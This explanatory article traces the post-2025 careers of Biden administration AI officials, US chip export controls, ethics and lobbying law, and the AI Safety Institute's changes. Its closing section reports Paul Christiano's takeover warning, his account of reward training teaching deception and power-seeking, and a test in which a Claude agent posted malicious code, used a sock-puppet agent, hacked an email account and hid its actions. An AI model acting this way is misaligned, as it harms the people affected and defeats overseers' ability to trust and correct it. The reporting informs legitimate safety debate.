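# Where Biden administration AI officials went after January 2025

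## The Biden administration's AI offices and the rules on leaving them

Between 2021 and January 2025, officials under President Joe Biden limited sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and wrote an executive order on AI safety, a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI, and a licensing rule for chip exports worldwide. Most of the senior officials were political appointees, who left when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. They now work at universities, think tanks and companies, including companies their rules covered. Many still argue in public about the dangers of AI and competition with China. They disagree about how soon to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at almost any cognitive task, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts in every field.

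### The offices in January 2025

The National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy for the president, handled the security side of AI policy. Jake Sullivan led it as national security adviser. Tarun Chhabra ran its technology work from 2021 to 2025 as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. The Aspen Security Forum's profile *Tarun Chhabra* credits Chhabra with leading policy on export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain technology abroad or require a licence to do so. Chhabra was also responsible for investment controls, data security and the diplomacy needed to win the cooperation of Japan, South Korea, India and the EU.

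Ben Buchanan, an academic who had written on cyber operations and AI, held several White House posts, including special adviser on AI. He later worked with the chief of staff's office and on domestic policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, had a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate AI work across agencies.

The other centre was the Department of Commerce under Secretary Gina Raimondo. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Its CHIPS office subsidised American chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the department's standards agency, tested frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025.

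The institute's leaders had very different professional backgrounds, which partly explains why they later dispersed. In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly. Rob Reich took leave from a Stanford professorship to serve as a senior adviser, and Mark Latonero moved from OSTP.

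A much larger group of specialists worked below these posts. In June 2024 the White House's *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* (2024) described agencies as hiring hundreds of AI professionals. Buchanan later said the total for 2023 and 2024 was probably more than a thousand.

### Four policies

The chip controls of October 2022 came first. They required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and some of the equipment for making them, and were meant to limit China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview Jordan Schneider recorded in late 2025, Buchanan traced the policy to a handful of people who arrived at the White House in 2021: Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. They relied on the "scaling laws", findings from 2020 that models improve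 predictably with more training compute. Sullivan gave the group freedom to work, and in September 2022 argued publicly for keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

Officials justified the controls by existing uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, so their case did not depend on AGI. The administration could have gone further and imposed a blanket ban on sales to China, but it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over chip-making equipment instead. In hindsight, Buchanan would have acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and would have used in 2022 the measure of chip performance that BIS adopted in 2023. This is Buchanan's account of his own policy, which he thinks has held up well, though he concedes that BIS, which has to enforce the controls, is chronically short of money.

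Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above a very high compute threshold and to share the results of safety tests. It also gave new tasks to agencies across the government. A large share went to the Commerce Department, and the AI Safety Institute took on part of that share.

The national security memorandum on AI followed a year later, in October 2024, and directed defence and intelligence agencies to bring frontier models into their work. Buchanan says many people in those agencies would answer that they had been doing AI since the 1980s. The memorandum was meant to change how they used AI, by getting the newest commercial models into classified systems soon after release and redesigning the work around those models.

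The last policy was the "AI diffusion rule", which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described it in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The rule required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and introduced the first controls on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

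### What the Trump administration undid

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He did not rescind the national security memorandum on AI then, but told the new national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The order did not change the October 2022 chip controls, which are Commerce Department regulations.

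On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date for the diffusion rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Commerce had still not rescinded it by May 2026, when GAO found that the rule remained legally in force. GAO also decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The Trump administration seems to have formally repealed Biden's worldwide AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reported that BIS had rescinded the rule while exempting US-headquartered firms in five countries. That matches a BIS rule in force since 19 November, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restores earlier licence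 requirements and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The Treasury and the NSC wrote the new rule, according to BIS (2026).

### The law on leaving office

People call movement between government and the industries it regulates or buys from the "revolving door". Federal law allows former officials of any rank to work for any employer, according to a federal regulation reprinted by the website CustomsMobile. The law does limit what they may do in those jobs, especially their contact with government. These limits are in section 207 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and breaking them is a crime.

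| Length | Who it covers | What the former official may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Everyone in the executive branch | Contact federal agencies or courts, for someone else, about a matter with specific parties that the official worked on personally and substantially |
| Two years | Everyone in the executive branch | Make the same contacts about a matter with specific parties that was pending under the official's responsibility in the last year of service |
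| One year | Senior officials: broadly, those above a high pay threshold, and the second tier of White House aides | Contact the former agency, for someone else, to seek official action on any matter |
| Two years | Very senior officials: the vice president, cabinet secretaries, some heads of White House offices and the top tier of aides | Contact the former agency, or top presidential appointees anywhere in the executive branch, to seek official action |
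| One year | Senior and very senior officials | Represent a foreign government or party before US agencies, or advise it on influencing their decisions |

The bans on contacting a former agency are the usual example of a "cooling-off period", a fixed time in which a former official may not lobby certain parts of government. The two-year ban covers Raimondo, as a cabinet secretary, and almost certainly Sullivan, as an assistant to the president. For officials in that group who left on 20 January 2025, the ban runs until 20 January 2027. The one-year bans on senior officials who left that day have lapsed.

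The words "specific parties" matter a great deal for AI policy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Post Employment QA for Non-Senior 2025* (2025) lists contracts, investigations and grants as typical cases. A chip subsidy for one manufacturer would count, and an agreement to test one company's models most likely would too. A regulation for a whole industry normally does not. Someone who helped write the October 2022 chip controls can therefore lobby to change them once any cooling-off period ends, or immediately if they lobby an agency the period does not cover.

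The larger gap is advice, which the statute mostly leaves unrestricted. It covers only communications and appearances, with narrow exceptions such as work for foreign governments and the use of confidential information from some trade and treaty talks. Former officials may plan a company's campaign, explain how officials in their old office think and draft a letter for a colleague to sign. The colleague may deliver the letter because the restrictions apply only to the former official. People leaving the executive branch may also contact Congress on a company's behalf.

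The rules are less strict for universities than for companies or most think tanks. The cooling-off bans do not apply to employees of an accredited university who contact the government on its behalf. Think tanks that grant no degrees have no such exemption, but their fellows may still testify under oath and may make statements based on their own special knowledge if nobody pays them to do so.

### Biden's ethics pledge

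Biden asked more of political appointees. Under the pledge in Executive Order 13989, signed on his first day in office, senior appointees promised to stay away from their former agency for two years instead of one, and to observe the same limits with senior White House staff. Appointees also agreed not to lobby the administration's political appointees as registered lobbyists for at least two years. Senior appointees promised not to engage in "shadow lobbying" for one year, which The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) explains as advising lobbyists instead of lobbying directly. This promise partly closed the gap for advice.

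Trump revoked the pledge on 20 January 2025, in the same order that ended Biden's AI executive order. Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* criticised him for not replacing it. It is unclear whether the revocation freed those who had already signed, because Trump's 2025 order does not mention them. When he revoked his own first-term pledge in January 2021, he expressly released former employees. A strict reader could argue from the omission in 2025 that Biden's appointees are still bound, since they had accepted the promises as a condition of their jobs.

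In practice, the former appointees are very probably free of their promises, though the criminal statute still binds them. The promises and the procedure for enforcing them both depended on the order, which Trump revoked. Appointees who served until the last day had been out of office for only hours when he signed the revocation.

### One official's first year

Suppose a deputy assistant to the president on the NSC staff left on 20 January 2025 and joined an AI company that spring. Until 20 January 2026, this person could not email a former NSC colleague to ask for a change in chip policy on the company's behalf. The ban also covered such requests to the president, the vice president and OSTP, because the law treats the whole Executive Office of the President as a single agency. In an official example, a former official from elsewhere in the Executive Office could not contact the US Trade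 Representative's office for the same reason.

BIS is in Commerce, outside the Executive Office, so the new hire could have called it in the first week and argued for looser or tighter chip rules, even after years of helping to design those rules at the White House. The hire could also have contacted the Pentagon and Congress, and could have written the company's case for the NSC as long as someone else presented it.

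Two facts about the person's past could limit that freedom. Someone on loan to the NSC from Commerce would count as a former employee of both, so the one-year ban would also cover Commerce. And if the official had worked personally on a matter such as an investigation of the new employer, the permanent ban would bar them from trying to influence the government about that investigation on the company's behalf. If the pledge had survived, the ban on contacting the Executive Office would have lasted until January 2027, and drafting the case for the NSC would probably have broken the promise on shadow lobbying.

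### Where most of them went

The law thus left officials free to join AI companies immediately, but most of those who had worked on AI policy seem not to have done so. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics outlet, looked up the current jobs of 35 former Biden staff who had some role in AI policy and 10 people from a Defense Department office whom it considered less partisan. Most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

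The outlet mocks the Biden approach as excessively cautious, credits the first Trump administration with starting national AI policy, and portrays the former officials as waiting to write policy again. This hostility affects its judgement of the policies more than its count of employers, which anyone can check against public biographies. The count depends more on which 35 people the outlet chose. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has found over 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, but it searched the whole executive branch and listed only people who had joined such companies. Both findings can be true, since most senior officials never worked on AI policy.

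## White House security officials at universities and think tanks

Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan became professors after leaving the White House. Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, who worked on chip policy at the NSC, joined think tanks. Sullivan, Buchanan and McGuire have all publicly defended the chip controls since then. Buchanan expects AGI soon, while Sullivan wants a strategy that would work whether or not it comes.

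### Jake Sullivan at Harvard

Sullivan holds the Kissinger professorship in statecraft and world order at Harvard's Kennedy School and was teaching there in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

In January 2025, with three days left in office, he called Axios' *Behind the Curtain* to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead. If the United States got it wrong, he said, many more people could obtain extremely lethal weapons, many jobs could vanish and misinformation could spread unchecked. Governments had controlled nuclear weapons and early space technology, but private companies were building AI. He therefore expected a new relationship between those companies and the state, though he did not know whether regulation and some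 public support would be enough. He also thought Trump should try to agree on a global framework with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Sullivan told Axios he was not "an AI doomer". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a fierce critic of Biden's AI policy, had told him that a national security adviser should worry about whose technology the world's AI runs on, as well as about what could go wrong. Sullivan called this point very fair, and it has featured prominently in his writing since.

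### Eight possible futures

A year later he turned the uncertainty itself into a method. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published on 27 January, argue that most confident advice on AI depends on unstated guesses about the future. Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, had earlier built AI systems for the government. The two authors reduce the guesses to three questions:

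- Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits for a long while and is brilliant at some tasks but poor at others?
- Can rivals copy a breakthrough cheaply, for instance by stealing a model's weights or by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using and selling what others invent?

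Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations. The authors call them worlds and propose a policy for each.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise to get there first, with the tightest export controls |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead and slow down where safety needs it |
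| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI-enabled attacks and keep AI from rogue states |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to prepare defences, or hold back |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for a long contest |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on spreading the gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Get American systems adopted abroad first |
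| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default |

World 1 is the most dangerous. If AI can start to improve itself, even a narrow lead might decide the contest. If rivals cannot copy the leader, that lead will last, and if China is racing too, Washington has to act quickly. Sullivan and Feldman conclude that the government might need something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The government would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to secure, and several competing laboratories, which might be faster. It would tighten export controls as far as officials could enforce them and protect model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage. It would also have to talk to China, since neither country wants to lose control of a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement to slow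 down together but expect it to be fragile, because each side would distrust the other, struggle to check compliance and gain a great deal by cheating.

In World 7, China is still racing, but AI hits limits and anyone can copy it. Being first therefore brings little advantage, and the country whose systems spread fastest gains most. Private investors would probably underinvest in research that competitors could imitate. Washington would help finance data centres and networks abroad, and might release safe versions of important models for anyone to use. Export controls would be less useful, and in extreme cases might harm the American effort to win foreign markets.

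The same export controls are therefore essential in one world and possibly a mistake in another. Sullivan and Feldman propose that officials pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then guard against the worst outcomes in the other seven. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift between worlds, for example by tracking how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities.

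This is a good way to find out what two people disagree about. It is less useful for deciding who is right, since the paper doesn't assign probabilities to its worlds or say which one to expect. The argument is also somewhat circular, as the paper partly acknowledges, because tight export controls make copying harder and so help bring about the worlds in which such controls are worth having.

### "The Tech High Ground" and the Harvard forum

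Sullivan took a firmer position that spring. In *The Tech High Ground*, in the May/June 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, he described relaxing controls on advanced computing as voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages America and its allies have. This fits the January essay only if he thinks copying is fairly hard, or that policy should prepare for the possibility that it is.

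Most of the essay is about industry. Sullivan thinks Americans wrongly picture competition with China as a race with a finish line, while China tries to control the supplies and factories that everyone else depends on. He wants the United States to secure four lasting advantages: an industrial base that can both invent and manufacture, a military that adopts new technology quickly, wide use of American digital systems abroad, and a relationship with China stable enough to avoid disaster. As an example of the last, he cites the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

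He also rejects the idea that attention to safety slows America down. Companies and officials hesitate to adopt technology they do not trust, he argues, so testing AI systems before release should speed up their use. This is plausible for a hospital or an army deciding whether to buy a model, but less convincing for companies building the most advanced models, where a developer that stops to run tests may fall behind one that does not.

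Sullivan came closer to admitting this conflict at a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026. The Harvard Crimson reported his estimate that the United States was about six months ahead of China at the frontier, largely because it had access to advanced chips. He said that perhaps the most important race was to avoid "a race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary steps on safety. He did not think China was ready to agree on pacing frontier development, but he expected the two governments would eventually have to negotiate. He also disagreed with Senator Ted Cruz, who has argued that any killer robots should be American. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition and spoke alongside him, agreed that America led but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck".

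Sullivan and David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", served presidents of different parties but give similar estimates of the US lead over China in AI. Sacks put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). He concluded that overregulation could end the lead, while Sullivan worries more about what the two countries will skip in order to win.

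### Ben Buchanan at Johns Hopkins

Buchanan joined the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in 2025, according to The SAIS Observer's *Side-Channel with Professor Ben Buchanan* (2025). He is the school's Dmitri Alperovitch Assistant Professor. The *Ben Buchanan* page of his publisher, Penguin Random House, still listed him as a Johns Hopkins professor in September 2026.

Buchanan has been more willing than Sullivan to predict where AI is heading. In March 2025 the New York Times released a podcast interview with him, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. The host, Ezra Klein, said that AI researchers and former White House officials, including Buchanan, had been contacting him to warn that AGI was a couple of years away and would arrive during Trump's term. Buchanan told Klein that the Biden administration had been building a foundation for something that would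 arrive after it left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it.

Klein complained that people say perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive in two or three years, then turn vague about what to do. That was a reasonable complaint about the interview, but Buchanan gave a much fuller answer that autumn in an essay with Tantum (Teddy) Collins, a former NSC colleague.

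Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in the November/December issue of *Foreign Affairs*, propose an exchange between the government and the AI companies. The companies have so far raised their own money and needed little from Washington. The authors think this is ending, because further progress requires three things that only the government can supply or make easier:

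- **Electricity.** Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Without faster permits and grid connections, companies might build their most important data centres in the Gulf, where a foreign government could switch them off.
- **People.** A Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. The authors blame Trump's visa policies for driving such people away.
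- **Protection from spies.** A foreign service that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The government knows more about such attacks than any company does.

In return, the companies would help defence and intelligence agencies use their newest models and teach officials enough about AI to govern it. The paper justifies this partly by pointing to future decisions. If a single malicious user could one day design a deadly virus with AI, for example, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation even if that slowed innovation. Officials who barely understand the technology would make that choice badly and in a hurry.

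Buchanan and Collins ask for very little compulsion now. They want the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to keep examining models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Their model is the American railways of the nineteenth century, which private firms mostly planned and built while the government set rules on brakes and track widths. The plan is weakest if a company declines its side of the deal, because a government that has already provided the electricity and visas would have little left to bargain with.

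### What a lead in compute is for

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that even the best defence of the chip controls is that they buy time, and that a country which wastes the time gets "zero points". He divides the competition with China into three contests: building the best models, where compute helps most; winning users around the world; and using AI in national security. A country could build the best models and still fall behind overall.

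His example is the tank, which Britain and France developed during the First World War but never worked out how best to use. Germany did, and overran much of Europe with it in the Second. Buchanan fears that America will likewise invent the most powerful AI and that others will use it to surprise America. He wants someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the US Navy's nuclear fleet, to push the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI. He thinks the opposite is happening, and cites the dismissal of Vinh Nguyen, the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency.

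Buchanan also said he saw no sign of AI progress slowing, and pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to do some of the mathematics used in training AI. But he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence. His three contests matter even if AI stops well short of superintelligence, so his policy advice depends less on his forecast than the Klein interview might suggest.

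### Buchanan's work for Anthropic

The programme notes for The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025 described Buchanan as "not connected to an A.I. lab". By 30 May he was advising Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Albergotti (2025) wrote on the news site Semafor, in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, that he had been working for the company on safety and other issues. If the programme notes were accurate, he started between early March and the end of May. Neither Buchanan nor Anthropic appears to have published an exact date.

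Buchanan has since disclosed the work himself. The *Foreign Affairs* essay includes a note that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk the same in late 2025, which is the latest clear confirmation that the role continued. In April 2026, he responded in the Washington Examiner article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) to critics of his earlier ties to a funder of Anthropic. He said he had always worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. The statement does not show whether he was still advising Anthropic.

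The connection matters because Anthropic would gain from the electricity, visas and security help in the grand bargain, and the essay's headline figure for power demand is Anthropic's own. Albergotti also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Buchanan, an architect of the diffusion rule, opposed Trump's deal to send advanced chips to Gulf states. But Buchanan's main conviction, that computing power would decide the AI competition, predates Anthropic. He argued for it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020.

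### McGuire, Khan and Collins

Chris McGuire works on China and new technology as a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Unlike most people in this account, he was a career official. He was the NSC's deputy senior director for technology from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council's *Chris McGuire* page. He then returned to the State Department and stayed for the first months of Trump's second term.

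McGuire has become perhaps the most active public defender of the chip controls. In testimony titled *Protecting the Foundation*, he told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chip-making equipment are among the most powerful tools the United States has against China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in mid-November 2026 he went on Bloomberg to discuss chips and a planned Trump–Xi meeting, and on NPR to discuss a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. A council podcast that week linked the scandal to Chinese evasion of the controls.

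Saif Khan is a distinguished technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, according to IFP's *Saif Khan* page. After the NSC, he became Raimondo's main adviser on AI at the Commerce Department. Khan had argued for the policy before he helped to make it. The *Saif Khan* page at CSET, the Georgetown research centre where he used to work, lists a paper recommending that allies jointly control advanced chips and the machines that make them.

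Collins was the NSC's director for technology and national security from 2023 to 2025. His biographical note in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2025 listed only that former post. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, was more a protector of this group than a member of it. Buchanan credits Reed, Sullivan and the president with giving the staff political cover.

### Do the chip controls work?

The former officials argue that training and running the best models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, that China cannot make enough of them, and that restricting sales therefore keeps Chinese companies behind. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, Chinese substitutes and the cost to American firms.

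Many critics say that America's export controls drove China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replies in *The Tech High Ground* that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone in Washington contemplated the controls. He is right about the order of events, but that does not show that the controls had no effect on the pace. A Chinese company that can no longer buy from Nvidia has a new reason to buy from Huawei, regardless of when the government began funding Huawei's research.

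McGuire's argument about chip quantity is the better answer. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Four years after the first controls, China is still far from self-reliance. Sullivan said at the Harvard forum that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, which supports McGuire's view.

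Sullivan also said that smuggling and remote access, in which Chinese companies rent time on chips in other countries, raise China's effective share to nearly 40%, a much worse figure for the policy. These are round numbers from a public talk, but if they are roughly right, about nine-tenths of the computing power available to China comes through gaps in the controls. The equipment rules have had gaps as well. Jordan Schneider told Buchanan on ChinaTalk that exports of chip-making equipment had doubled after the controls began, and that the government might restrict one Chinese factory while the one across the street kept buying.

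Buchanan regards weak enforcement as the best argument against the chip export controls he helped write, but he does not accept that argument. He says the government could enforce the rules if it gave BIS the money and staff. This is more a plan than a defence of the Biden administration's record, since that administration had more than two years to do so. The leaks themselves suggest that American chips matter, because Chinese companies would hardly go to such trouble to get them if Chinese chips were good enough. Closing the gaps would therefore probably hurt those companies. The BIS rule of November 2026 targets remote access, but it is unclear whether BIS can police data centres abroad.

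The controls have also hurt American companies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes major damage to the American chip-making equipment sector, one of the few parts of the chip industry in which the United States still manufactures at the cutting edge. An expert comment on Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), warns that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Buchanan would agree, since he calls the lead in data centres only the beginning of the competition.

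On this evidence, the controls have probably slowed China, though by much less than the written rules would suggest. We can't easily tell how much better they might have done, because Washington has changed them. In January 2026 the Trump administration reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes. Sullivan's team had once run a classified simulation of the AI competition, but he admitted in an interview reposted by TechYes that they had not considered that the United States might roll back its own controls.

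## Officials from Commerce, the AI Safety Institute and the science office

Officials who worked on AI at the Commerce Department moved to more varied jobs than the White House group. Paul Christiano, who led testing at the AI Safety Institute, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026. Two months later he warned that AI systems might take control from humans within three years. His colleague Elham Tabassi runs AI research at a think tank, and Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, helps lead a nonprofit that retrains workers. Two senior people from the department's CHIPS office went to OpenAI, and Saif Khan joined the Institute for Progress.

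### The AI Safety Institute's leaders

The AI Safety Institute was part of Commerce's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, oversaw agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. She left in February 2025, as Insurance Journal reported, and later joined Anthropic. Commerce named six other leaders in 2024.

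| Leader | Role at the institute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, designing and running tests of frontier models | Former head of a research team at OpenAI |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Career scientist and manager at NIST |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer, shaping the strategy and explaining it to outsiders | Anthropologist who directed an AI division at the University of Southern California |
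| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer who had managed operations at Commerce's Economic Development Administration |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser, in charge of relations with civil society groups | Political scientist at Stanford |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office at OSTP, where he helped with the AI executive order |

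Christiano's tests focused on abilities that matter to national security. Reich was supposed to bring in views from outside government and the AI companies, and Latonero was supposed to build a worldwide network of similar institutes.

### Two new names

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

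FedScoop judged that CAISI's main role looked more or less the same as the institute's, because it would still make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for abilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick also asked it to compare American systems with those of rivals and to search foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control.

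The mission changed more outside the laboratory. Raimondo's team had hired Latonero to help countries agree on how to test AI. Lutnick instead told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. He also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, but listed no duty like Reich's work with civil society.

Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Testers can show fairly directly whether a model helps someone to make a weapon. They would find it much harder to show in advance that a future model would escape human control, the danger Christiano fears most. Lutnick's wording probably made research on that danger a lower priority, though it did not forbid it.

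The centre has been unstable since then. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over supervision. By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

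The same report found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started to ask why. Two unnamed former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They are the only sources for this claim, as the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The end of publication is the more serious problem, because outsiders can no longer check whether anyone has changed the findings.

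### Christiano between government and OpenAI

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The foundation said he remained in government as a senior technical adviser at CAISI but would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, the work for which Raimondo had recruited him.

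It is unclear whether Christiano still advises the centre. Patel (2026) introduced him in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview released on 16 November, as head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, and did not mention a current government job. Christiano founded that organisation to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If he still works for the government, the legal limits on former officials do not yet apply to him.

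AI safety researchers disagreed about the appointment in the comments on Christiano's LessWrong post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One critic thought that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that by joining the board Christiano had committed himself to not discussing the companies honestly. Others found the role defensible. One quoted OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, which allows the committee to halt the release of a model. Another commenter doubted that this power would prevent the worst outcomes, arguing that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company before release.

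Christiano replied that he owned no OpenAI shares and had none when he joined NIST. He also acknowledged that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which commenters said included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never addressed it in public. This gives the critics some reason to worry about his candour, although his November remarks were not cautious.

### The warning at the Hinton Lectures

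On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that anybody who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the takeover or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable.

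Christiano's reasoning starts with how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so a model that fools the grader can score as well as one that does the work properly. Training then strengthens the deception. Christiano helped to invent the best-known version of this method, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Hinton now regard it as a temporary fix that rewards high scores rather than a real wish to help.

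Two months earlier, Christiano (2026) had warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that training agents to maximize reward might give them goals that are merely correlated with reward. Such agents could have reasons to seek power and resources, weaken human control and hide what they had done.

In Toronto he gave a recent example from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request. It also hacked a maintainer's email and tried to hide what it had done.

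The episode is good evidence that agents will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, even when nobody has asked them to. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, which would require goals that last beyond a single task and much greater abilities. Christiano expects these abilities to come from AI that does AI research. Once such research is fully automated, better training methods would produce more and better AI systems for research, which would improve the methods again, eventually resulting in superintelligence. He thinks that within six months this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

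Christiano is much less sure of the timing. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while his estimate ranges from several months to several years. He also says there is only very uncertain evidence that such a feedback loop would overcome shortages of computing power. If the loop were weak, or if automation took until the 2030s, most of the risk he sees in the next three years would disappear, though the problem with rewards would remain.

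### How high is "high"?

Christiano gave different estimates for different conditions. In his September statement, he put the overall risk of losing control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. In Toronto, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip", but only if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because he hoped governments would step in.

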